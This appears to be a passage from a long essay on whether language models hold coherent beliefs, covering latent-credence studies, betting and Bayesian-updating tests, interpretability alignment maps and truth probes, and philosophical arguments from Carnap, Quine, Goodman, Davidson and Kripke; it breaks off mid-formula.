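Researchers can check whether one belief explains a model's answers to many questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

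Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to judge how likely something was, and in the other 13 it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three equivalent versions. For example, in one version the model might be told to screen patients whose probability of disease is at least one third. In another, missing a case was twice as bad as an unnecessary test. In the third, the model could accept a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. To get the best average result, the model should say yes in all three versions when the probability is above one third.

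Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all the answers about a case with one hidden number, $z$, which lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief. If $a_j = 1$ means yes to decision $j$, their assumption is that

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{\Pr(a_j = 0 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

Both $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case in a domain. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher $z$ makes yes more likely. Together, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine the cutoff, the value of $z$ at which yes and no are equally likely. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the change from no to yes more abrupt.

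Without restrictions like these, one number could encode any behaviour. Someone could write the 13 decisions as the digits of a number, such as 0.1011001110100, and read each answer from its place. Testing the method on answers it hasn't seen rules out this trick, but a flexible enough formula might still predict the answers of a model that screened patients at a risk of 10 or 60 per cent but not at 30, even though that pattern wouldn't make sense as a response to a belief about risk. Wilder points out in an essay on the same subject that strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. If every decision had a sharp cutoff, the restricted formula would allow at most 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of 13 decisions.

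Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on one set of cases, then estimated $z$ for new cases from the three probability questions and used it to predict the decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers to the probability questions. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and $z$ explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing a more flexible curve, made almost no difference.

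For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. It was less predictive for weaker models, which also treated equivalent decisions differently. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another version of the decision.

This is good evidence that a capable model's answers fit together, but weaker evidence that they come from one set of beliefs. If 16 doctors each answered one of the questions about every patient, they would all worry more about an elderly patient with diabetes than a healthy young one. One number per patient would then predict their answers quite well, even though no doctor had answered more than one question about any patient. The 16 prompts were likewise separate, so the answers could agree because the network responds to the same evidence in similar ways each time. The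 result supports attributing stable tendencies to the network or the assistant character, but it doesn't show that one stored credence produced all the answers.

### Bets that don't match stated beliefs

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events, then told them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 should bet against the event if the market gives it 0.7, even though by the model's own estimate the event is more likely than not.

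At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its stated probabilities favoured, and for the GPT models the share was often less than half. The models may have revised their probabilities after seeing the market's figure. This would explain smaller bets, but a model that moved from 0.6 to 0.65 should still bet against the event if the market's figure was above 0.65.

The bets weren't random. The models mostly chose the same side whether the instructions were to maximise expected money or its logarithm, which favours more cautious bets. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with their beliefs. One possibility is that different beliefs lie behind the answers and the bets. Another is that the models have one set of beliefs but bet on whatever they think will happen, regardless of the price. Most of them could bet correctly in simpler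 cases such as a coin toss, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. But it would fit the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study, which were reluctant to bet on unlikely events at good odds. (So would an aversion to risk.)

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Concordance measures whether a model ranks cases correctly, and the formula allows a different cutoff for each decision. A model could therefore have excellent concordance and still bet badly, for example by accepting bets only above a probability of one half, whatever the odds. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of cutoffs is closer to Pal and colleagues' test. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model there, came close to the cutoffs in its instructions, so the mismatch may have shrunk as models improved. But none of those cutoffs was above one third, so Smolin and Wilder did not test whether a model would bet against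 something it thought likely.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A believer can change its mind without being inconsistent, as long as it doesn't hold the old and new beliefs at the same time. To test how well models revise their probabilities, Pal and colleagues gave them part of a patient's medical record, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. The new probabilities differed substantially from what Bayes' theorem implied, given the models' own earlier estimates. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability based on the full record predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the one based on part of it. These changes happened within one conversation, so they are evidence against treating the conversation as a rational believer.

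Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms for updating beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. But they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them. Reading a blood test result in a prompt seems similar enough to being told something for the norms to apply, at least if the model has beliefs.

Beliefs can also change when no new evidence arrives. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times without giving a number. From each piece of reasoning, they then sampled five independent estimates of the probability. They measured how much the reasoning mattered by

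$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between pieces of reasoning}}{\text{total variance for the case}}.$$

This would be 0 if the reasoning made no difference, and 1 if every estimate that followed the same reasoning was identical. It was typically around 0.5, so about half the variation in the estimates came from differences in the model's reasoning.

Answers also predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, as one would expect of answers from a single doctor compared with answers from a group of 16. This is a reason to treat each conversation as having its own beliefs. But answers that followed different reasoning still predicted each other fairly well, so conversations with the same network have many beliefs in common.

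To test whether a model's answers within one conversation are coherent, an evaluator should ask the related questions after the same piece of reasoning. Suppose a model estimates a patient's chance of kidney disease at 20 per cent after one piece of reasoning and 50 per cent after another. Neither conversation contains a contradiction, but a doctor who asked only once would not know how different the answer could have been.

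## How a verdict of coherence depends on the evaluator's categories

Suppose someone asks a model to sort six animals into pairs. It puts the whale with the shark, the bat with the sparrow, and the bear with the horse.

| Pair | Biological class | Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Whale and shark | Mammal and fish | Both sea |
| Bat and sparrow | Mammal and bird | Both air |
| Bear and horse | Both mammals | Both land |

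The model is inconsistent if the evaluator groups the animals by biological class, because it keeps two mammals together but puts the other two with a fish and a bird. But the same answers follow one rule for all six animals, without a mistake, if the evaluator groups them by habitat.

The person could have avoided the problem by asking for pairs of the same biological class. But a model's activations don't come with an instruction that specifies which categories to use. If a researcher finds that the activation for "whale" is close to the activation for "shark", they can't tell from the numbers alone whether the model has made a mistake about mammals or correctly represented two sea animals.

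### An argument for relativity

The example suggests a general argument with three premises:

1. Only contents that can be true or false can be consistent or inconsistent.
2. Nobody can say what content a state or an answer has without using categories.
3. The evaluator supplies those categories.

If all three are true, a verdict of consistency is relative to a framework, meaning the categories, labels and rules of inference the evaluator holds fixed.

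Even to identify a formal contradiction, an evaluator has to interpret some of what a model accepts, though very little interpretation may be enough. Suppose a model accepts a sentence and also accepts the same sentence with "not" added. The evaluator can apparently call this inconsistent without knowing what the sentence is about, but must still interpret "not" as negation. If "not" meant "certainly", the model could consistently accept both sentences.

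The claim that interpretation needs categories is also hard to deny. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can locate an internal state, change it and measure the effects without knowing what it stands for. Such experiments show only that the state behaves regularly, and a regular state could still represent something false or contradict another state.

Evaluators choose which categories to test, but they can also find out which ones the model uses, so the weakest premise is that the evaluator supplies the categories. For example, they could ask the model to place an ostrich, which belongs with the sparrow by biological class and with the bear and the horse by habitat. If the model puts the ostrich with the bear and then a penguin with the whale, the evaluator hasn't simply imposed habitat on its answers, because habitat was a hypothesis about the model that those answers could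 have contradicted.

A verdict of consistency depends on the categories used, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. The model is inconsistent by class and consistent by habitat, and both statements are true. In the same way, a passenger walking forward through a moving train might be travelling at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. A problem arises only if someone asks whether the model is consistent without saying by what standard.

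### Questions inside a framework and questions about it

Rudolf Carnap's "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950) distinguishes questions asked inside a framework from questions about the framework itself. Whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred is a question of the first kind, and anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic can work out the answer. Whether numbers really exist is a question of the second kind. Carnap thought that such questions had no true or false answer, and that people should treat them as practical decisions about whether a way of speaking is useful.

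Testing whether the model sorts animals consistently by biological class assumes a framework based on class. Whether to use that framework or one based on habitat depends on what the model is for. A rescue service that uses it to decide whether to send a boat should test for habitat, while a vet who uses it to choose a drug should test for biological class.

W. V. O. Quine denied any sharp line between the two kinds of question. He thought that evidence bears on people's beliefs as a whole, including their choice of categories. He seems to be right about the model, because where it places the ostrich and the penguin is evidence for describing it in terms of habitat. But the vet still has good reason to test for biological class. "Inconsistent by class" would be a poor description of how the model works, but a useful warning to someone who needs the model to recognise mammals.

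### Gavagai and grue

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but as Rane and colleagues explain, it might also mean a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the linguist observes would fit all three translations equally well. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", which raises the same difficulty.

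Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares the problem of telling whether a word refers to rabbits or to their undetached parts with the case of an image classifier that learned to use "wolf" for snow. The classifier's case is easier than the comparison suggests, because a picture of a wolf on grass would show whether the classifier applies the label to the animal or to the snow. No picture could separate rabbits from their undetached parts.

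Quine's example also undermines verdicts of consistency less than one might expect. Suppose the speaker both affirms and denies "gavagai" of the same scene at the same moment. The two responses conflict whether the word means a rabbit, a rabbit stage or a rabbit part. Quine's rival translations change what the speaker is talking about, but they can leave the pattern of conflicts unchanged. Switching from biological class to habitat changes that pattern, and therefore the verdict.

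Nelson Goodman described a more troublesome kind of category in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds dug up in 2031.

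A model might describe newly found emeralds as green until the end of 2029 and as blue from then on. An evaluator who thinks in terms of green and blue would say the model had changed its verdict for no reason, while one who thinks in terms of grue would say it had applied the same category throughout.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems artificial depends on which categories one starts with. People who start with "green" and "blue" have to mention a date to define "grue", which can make it seem artificial. Something is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is green and nobody does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". To choose between categories, Goodman preferred those that people have already used in many successful predictions. This rules out "grue", but it relies on the history of human language,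 which is part of the evaluator's framework.

A probe trained to detect truth may instead learn a category that matches truth only in its training data. One such category contains true sentences without the word "not" and false sentences with it. In a training set without negations, the sentences in this category are exactly the true ones. A probe could track the category with complete consistency and still be wrong about every negated sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes that classified most ordinary statements correctly but did worse than chance on negated ones.

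### Davidson's reply

Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that schemes of categories cannot differ as radically as some philosophers had claimed. To treat a stranger's noises as a language, an interpreter has to match them with beliefs, and can do so only by assuming that most of those beliefs are true and consistent, as far as the interpreter can tell. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. If no interpretation worked, the interpreter would have no grounds for saying that the stranger had a scheme of categories.

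Rane and colleagues describe Aristotelian and Newtonian physics as incommensurable, meaning that nobody can judge the claims of one by the standards of the other. Yet they explain in ordinary English that the Aristotelian idea of motion covers changes of quality, while the Newtonian idea concerns projectiles. This supports Davidson, because explaining how two frameworks differ requires a good deal of common ground.

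They also give the example of young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and then say that the tall glass contains more. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the children's lack of an adult concept of volume. A more charitable interpreter might suppose that "more" means "reaches higher" to the children, in which case they are right. Further behaviour could help to decide between these readings. For example, a thirsty child who insists on the tall glass probably thinks that it has more to drink.

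Charity makes coherence harder to measure. If an evaluator chooses the interpretation under which a model's answers agree best, the answers will agree partly because of that choice. Six animals can be sorted into three pairs in 15 ways, and a determined interpreter could probably find something in common between the members of every pair. The remedy is to choose the interpretation using some of the answers and test it on others. An evaluator who decides that the model is sorting by habitat should predict where it will put the ostrich before asking. Smolin and Wilder similarly fitted their formula to one set of cases and tested it on another.

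### Interpretations that make anything coherent

Someone defending a model could always invent more complicated contents for its representations. Suppose a model calls dolphins mammals when a pupil asks and fish when a cook asks. The defender could say that "fish" in the model's answers means "a fish, or a dolphin if a cook is asking". On that reading, the model has made no mistake and has not contradicted itself. Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem, because adding an "or" to a state's content can turn any error into a success. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the problem may have practical consequences for research on neural networks.

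The mathematician Max Newman found a more general version in 1928. Bertrand Russell had suggested that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, that is, how things are related and not what they are like. Newman replied that any large enough collection of things has any structure one likes, if one is free to choose the relations.

Suppose someone claims that the four internal states of a small network, A, B, C and D, represent the four seasons. There are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways to pair the states with the seasons. For any pairing, we can say that one state "leads to" another if its season comes just before the other's, and the states then form a cycle just as the seasons do. This would work equally well for any four objects, so we learn nothing about the network from the claim except that it has four states.

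The claim becomes informative if "leads to" has to refer to the transitions the network actually makes. Suppose it moves from A to B, then to C, then to D and back to A. Only four of the 24 pairings fit, because choosing which season A represents determines the other three. If the network instead alternated between A and C, or between B and D, no pairing would fit and the claim would be false.

The four remaining pairings differ in whether A represents winter or summer, but in all of them the network goes through the seasons in order. So an evaluator can sometimes judge coherence before knowing what each state represents. To find out what the states represent, they could check which one occurs when the input describes snow.

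Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a related result about neural networks. Researchers often claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and they test the claim by changing the network's activations. For example, the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If someone replaced that record with one from a text in which the giver was named first, the algorithm would output "Kristi".

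Researchers make the same change in a network by using an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges an activation so that the supposed record occupies its own set of numbers. They replace those numbers with the corresponding ones from the other sentence, reverse the map and let the network continue. They train the map to make the network's output match the algorithm's, then measure how often the outputs match on new examples.

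Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, a perfect one exists for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof also assumes, mainly, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that can produce it. Under these assumptions, researchers learn nothing from a successful alignment about how the network works that they couldn't have learned from its outputs.

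The theorem holds because no two inputs produce the same activation. In effect, the map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's output for that input, and return an activation that makes the network produce the same output. The map therefore performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network, much as a complex probe can compute a property instead of reading it from the activations.

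This also happened in experiments. With a sufficiently complex map, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm for "Juana" and "Kristi" to untrained language models with random weights in every test. These models could not do the task, so the experiments went further than the theorem. In another task, certain information seemed harder to find in a small network's third layer than in its earlier layers when the maps were simple, but the difference disappeared with more complex maps. An evaluator's conclusion about what a layer represents can therefore depend on which maps they allow.

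### Ruling out bad interpretations

One way to exclude bad interpretations is to require simple ones. A list that assigns each of 100 animals to one of three groups needs about 158 bits ($\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ per animal) and grows with every new animal, while the instruction "sort them by habitat" stays the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link understanding to compression, since a good explanation is shorter than the data and predicts more of it. A simplicity requirement rules out lists and lookup tables, but it does much less to rule out "grue", whose definition is only a few words longer than that of "green" however many emeralds there are.

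An interpretation should also fit how the network uses its states, a requirement that reduced the 24 pairings to four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. Predicting the same outputs isn't enough. But researchers need a map to compare the steps with the activations, and the theorem shows that any suitable algorithm can pass if the map is free enough. So this requirement helps only if something also limits the map.

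Researchers usually allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, a linear map came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and its success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they cannot formally justify that impression. Linear maps sometimes outperformed the model itself, which suggests they too may learn part of the task. There is also evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss.

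Testing the map on new kinds of cases seems more promising. The complex maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but Sutter and colleagues found that they failed on names that had not appeared in training. A map that captures how a model keeps track of the giver should work whatever the giver is called. Researchers can run this test without knowing in advance how the network encodes information. They still have to decide which changes should make no difference, but the view that names are irrelevant here is much easier to defend than the view that all representations are linear.

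The philosopher David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that interpreters should favour natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Biological class is a good candidate. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can infer that it breathes air and that the females produce milk. Habitat supports fewer inferences, although it does help predict body shape. But what is natural in biology may not be natural in a particular network. If later layers respond to habitat but not to class, habitat is the better category for explaining the model's behaviour, though class may still be better for judging its knowledge of animals.

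### Redefining "true"

These difficulties may also apply to the categories "true" and "false". *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when researchers change the definition of "true" but not the model. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including false statements, statements about invented things ("Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and statements from fiction ("Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). They then trained a second probe on the same activations, but also labelled one of the other groups as true. If the model clearly separates true from false, the second probe should still recognise the ordinary truths.

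Across sixteen models, labelling invented statements about the locations of cities as true changed only about 2 per cent of the probe's original "true" verdicts. Labelling random activations as true had nearly the same effect, so the invented statements themselves made little difference. For definitions of words, labelling invented statements as true changed 3,233 of 6,915 "true" verdicts, or 47 per cent, while labelling fictional statements as true changed only 6 per cent.

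Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. The models had probably read about Bikini Bottom, and their activations for fictional statements were far from those for true statements. Their activations for invented statements were much closer to those for both true and false statements.

Changing how statements are labeled could cause a probe to make errors. Suppose a single number represents each statement, with invented statements at 1, false ones at 2 and true ones at 3. A cutoff at 2.5 separates the true statements from the rest. But if the labels group invented statements with true ones, no single cutoff can separate that group from the false statements, so the probe must misclassify some statements.

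Dies and colleagues conclude that the large shifts reveal weaknesses in how the models represent truth. But the imaginary model represents truth well by the original definition. It fails only when tested against a different definition, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model to support both. The safer conclusion is that how researchers classify invented statements has little effect on a probe's verdicts about cities but may greatly affect its verdicts about definitions. The effect also varied between models, and for some the probe dropped more than half of its original "true" verdicts about definitions.

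### Concepts with no human counterpart

All of these tests begin with a category that people already have. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether models also use distinctions that no human concept adequately captures, which they call xeno-representations. They first count the possible distinctions. A network's $N$ possible internal states can be divided in $2^N$ ways into those that have some property and those that don't. Four states allow 16 such properties, and 300 states allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so people could describe only a tiny fraction of them.

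As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, so this doesn't show that any model uses an alien concept. Their point about the existing evidence is stronger. Probes need labels, which people choose. Even when a method finds patterns without labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can name those patterns. So the fact that interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts is weak evidence that models contain only familiar ones.

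One proposed way to find other kinds is to look for an internal state that researchers can reliably locate, that affects the model's behaviour when they change it, and for which every attempt at a stable description fails. The proposal is a research programme with hypothetical examples but no confirmed case. One imagined state responds to a deceptive promise, a misleading cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. People might call it "a broken expectation", but this would be only approximately right.

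Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the opposite conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. This gives researchers a reason to proceed as if it were true, but isn't evidence for it.

Davidson's argument applies only partly here. His interpreter could observe only what a speaker said and did, while researchers can change a network's activations directly. They could have good evidence that a state affects the network's behavior without being able to translate it. But they could not yet say when the state was wrong, or that it contradicted anything. No evaluator could judge whether a completely untranslatable state was consistent or inconsistent. The imagined state for broken expectations is different, because its rough description already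 suggests which inputs ought to activate it.

An evaluator can also mistake an unfamiliar category for incoherence. If a model sorts animals into groups that don't match class, habitat, size or diet, it might be sorting them at random, or it might be using a rule nobody has thought of. Repeating the task in different words would help distinguish these, because a rule should produce the same groups again.

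### When different models agree

If independently trained models arrived at the same categories, it would seem less likely that evaluators had imposed them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models, including text models and image models, converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes their main measure. Researchers give two models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input in each model's activations. If $N_1(i)$ and $N_2(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours for input $i$, the score is the average over all inputs of

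$$\frac{|N_1(i) \cap N_2(i)|}{k}.$$

For example, if the whale's three nearest neighbours are the shark, the dolphin and the seal in one model, and the dolphin, the seal and the bear in the other, the whale's score is 2/3.

The score depends on the evaluator's choices, such as $k$, the number of nearest neighbours compared for each input. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between text and image models falls sharply as the number of inputs grows if $k$ stays fixed, but stays stable if $k$ grows in proportion. This makes sense because a larger collection contains closer neighbours, and two models may agree that a whale is more like a dolphin than a horse while disagreeing about which dolphin it most resembles.

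Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even if they have not become meaningfully more alike. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of activations disappeared. Which inputs were neighbours still matched substantially across models, but the distances between them did not. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a shared overall arrangement.

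Agreement about neighbours is evidence that models find some of the same similarities, but it doesn't determine where one category ends and another begins. A whale could have both the shark and the dolphin as neighbours in every model, which would be compatible with dividing animals by habitat or by class. Models that learn from similar material could also share its mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, arguing that the hypothesis lacks a strong enough criterion for what a representation is about. Even if two models agreed perfectly, each could still contradict itself in the same places.

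### Letting the model define its own states

An evaluator might be able to avoid supplying any categories by letting the model's behaviour define them, so that two prompts count as putting the model in the same state if it continues both in the same way. The Myhill–Nerode tests of the taxi models also compare continuations, but they use the real street map to decide which routes should lead to the same state.

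Without an outside standard like the street map, the test cannot find an inconsistency. Suppose the taxi model allows a left turn at a certain corner when the taxi arrives from the north but not when it arrives from the south, although the street is open in both cases. An evaluator using the map would conclude that the model treats one place in two ways. But if the evaluator counts every difference in behaviour as a difference in state, the two arrivals are simply different states, and the model can never treat the same state differently. The evaluator must still choose which continuations to compare and how large a difference in probability to ignore.

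A more useful approach is to get the standard from the model as well. The evaluator could ask the model what rule it used to pair the animals. If it answers "habitat", they could ask where penguins find their food and whether a penguin belongs with the whale or the sparrow. They could also ask whether two descriptions of a patient mean the same thing, then check whether the model gives both the same diagnosis. In the potemkin experiments, models were similarly asked to judge examples they had written themselves. A model that fails such a test has broken a rule it stated, whether or not the evaluator would have chosen that rule.

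Judging a model by its own rule still depends partly on the evaluator's framework, because the evaluator has to interpret words such as "same", "not" and "habitat" in the model's answers. Someone could defend the model by claiming that it uses "habitat" to mean "habitat, except for penguins". But they would need another exception for each new failure, and the interpretation would soon be as long as a list of the answers. Repeated violations of the rule are therefore hard to explain away.

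Success is less conclusive, because it covers only the model's stated rule and the cases the evaluator tried. A model could sort a hundred animals correctly by habitat and still give the wrong answer when asked whether whales have gills.

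## Telling a coherent representation from rigidly applied categories

Suppose a programmer types two entries for each of a hundred animals, one for its category and one for how it breathes. The programmer thinks whales are fish, so the whale's entries are "fish" and "gills". The program returns the same entries no matter how someone phrases the question. As long as the programmer typed compatible entries, its answers won't contradict each other, and it would pass most tests of categories and relations.

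The program's weakness appears only when something changes. If a user explains that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk, the program can't detect that this fits badly with "fish". It also can't move the whale to another category, or divide a category whose members have too little in common. If the programmer then corrects the first entry to "mammal" but forgets the second, the program will answer that whales are mammals with gills, because only the programmer keeps the two entries consistent.

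A language model would resemble this program if it applied its categories in the same way whatever the evidence. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the coherence of beliefs at one time from the rationality of changes in belief over time. A lookup table can meet the first standard perfectly and still fail the second completely. They also point out that people can learn about the world from a dictionary, although the dictionary doesn't seem to know anything.

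### A finite record fits many rules

Asking more questions of the same kind would not show whether a model is using a table. Saul Kripke explains why in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and who now answers that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, given what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant "quus":

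$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done fits both rules. If she replies that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Goodman's "grue" also matches a familiar category in every case so far, but Kripke asks which rule a person was following, and whether any fact about her determines the answer.

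A model that has sorted a hundred animals correctly by habitat might be using a rule about habitat, a table with a hundred entries, or a rule that works for those hundred and puts every other animal on land. Testing another animal would expose the last two, but a slightly longer table would fit the new record as well. Examining the model's internal workings doesn't fully settle which rule it is using either. Kripke notes that real machines break down, and a machine's physical workings alone don't determine which of its outputs are mistakes.

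An evaluator only has to rule out the plausible rival explanations, not every possible one. Tests of change are especially useful for this because the table needed to pass them grows so quickly. Suppose a user might mention any combination of ten relevant facts about each of a hundred animals. A table would need $100 \times 2^{10} = 102{,}400$ entries to respond sensibly to every combination. A system that worked out what the facts implied would need far fewer, and would be a much better explanation of a model that passed.

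### What orderly revision requires

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed a set of postulates for revising beliefs. The main ones are roughly as follows:

1. Accept the new claim.
2. Stay consistent, unless the new claim contradicts itself.
3. Give up no more than necessary. If the new claim is compatible with everything already believed, give up nothing.

For example, suppose someone believes three sentences:

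- Willa lives in the sea.
- Everything that lives in the sea is a fish.
- Willa weighs thirty tonnes.

She then learns that Willa is not a fish. She has to give up the first sentence or the second, but she doesn't have to give up both, and she has no reason to change her mind about Willa's weight.

The postulates don't determine which of the two sentences should go. If she sees Willa in the sea every day, she should drop the generalisation. But she could keep it and conclude that Willa doesn't live in the sea after all, then do the same for the next whale, and for every dolphin and seal. Each revision would satisfy the postulates, yet her category of fish would never change. (The formal version of the third postulate is weaker still. When the new claim conflicts with the old beliefs, it allows someone to discard all of them, so theorists usually add a ranking of which beliefs to give up last.)

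Bayes' theorem takes the strength of the evidence into account. If $F$ is the claim that Willa is a fish and $E$ is a report that she feeds her young on milk, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.99 that Willa is a fish, or odds of 99 to 1, and the report is a thousand times more likely if she isn't one. The odds become 99 to 1,000, so the credence falls to about 0.09. Someone who started at 0.999999 would still be at about 0.999 after the same report. In Bayesian terms, a completely rigid category is a credence of exactly 1, which no evidence can change.

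### What has to stay fixed

In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that people can doubt some things only by taking others for granted. For a report of milk to count against classifying an animal as a fish, a reasoner has to assume that fish don't produce milk and that the witness can recognise milk. Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put for the door to turn. Every reasoner therefore holds something fixed, and a representation can be coherent without everything in it being open to revision at once. A lookup table is different because it holds everything fixed.

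He also compared these assumptions to a riverbed, which shifts much more slowly than the water, although there is no sharp line between the two. One certainty he gave as an example was that nobody had ever been on the moon. He wrote this shortly before his death in 1951, and the first moon landing took place in 1969, the year the book was published.

A rigid scheme and a coherent representation differ in degree. The difference depends on how much evidence it takes to change a category and how many related claims change with it, both of which researchers can measure.

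### Updating on evidence

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether evidence in a prompt changes a model's probabilities by the right amount. In one example, a speaker says they prefer reading social observers, and the model has to continue "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured how much the remark changed the odds between the two names. In separate prompts, they gave the model each name and measured the probability it assigned to the remark. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds should have changed by a factor equal to the ratio of those two probabilities, which is the model's own likelihood ratio.

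They did this for 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and context, then computed the correlation between the logarithms of the expected and observed changes, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion weights. Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size.

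But the coefficient ignores how far a model moves. A model that always moved the log odds a tenth as far as it should would score a perfect 1, even though its beliefs would be quite rigid. All the models in the study moved too little. Among those for which Imran and colleagues give details, the slope of observed against expected changes was between 0.30 and 0.48. At 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by four would only about double them. Even the best of these models moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. The study covered only models that hadn't been further trained as assistants, so current chatbots may behave differently.

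On their conference poster, Imran and colleagues conclude that larger models form more coherent world models, which they update with evidence. The results are evidence against a fixed table, whose odds would never change. But a system that had only learned which phrases tend to occur near which names could also score well, because the same association would make "social observers" suggest Austen and Austen suggest "social observers". *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the coefficient to stated beliefs and to beliefs that a probe reads from activations, and describes it as a measure of self-consistency. A model with the false belief that Austen's admirers disliked social observers could update coherently in the wrong direction.

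### Drifting without evidence

Beliefs should also stay put when there is no new evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers still in view. A model's own guesses tell it nothing new about the world, so it shouldn't be able to predict that they will change its mind in a particular direction. Formally, if $\theta_n$ is the model's set of probabilities after $n$ answers, then for any later step

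$$E[\theta_{n+k} \mid \text{the first } n \text{ answers}] = \theta_n.$$

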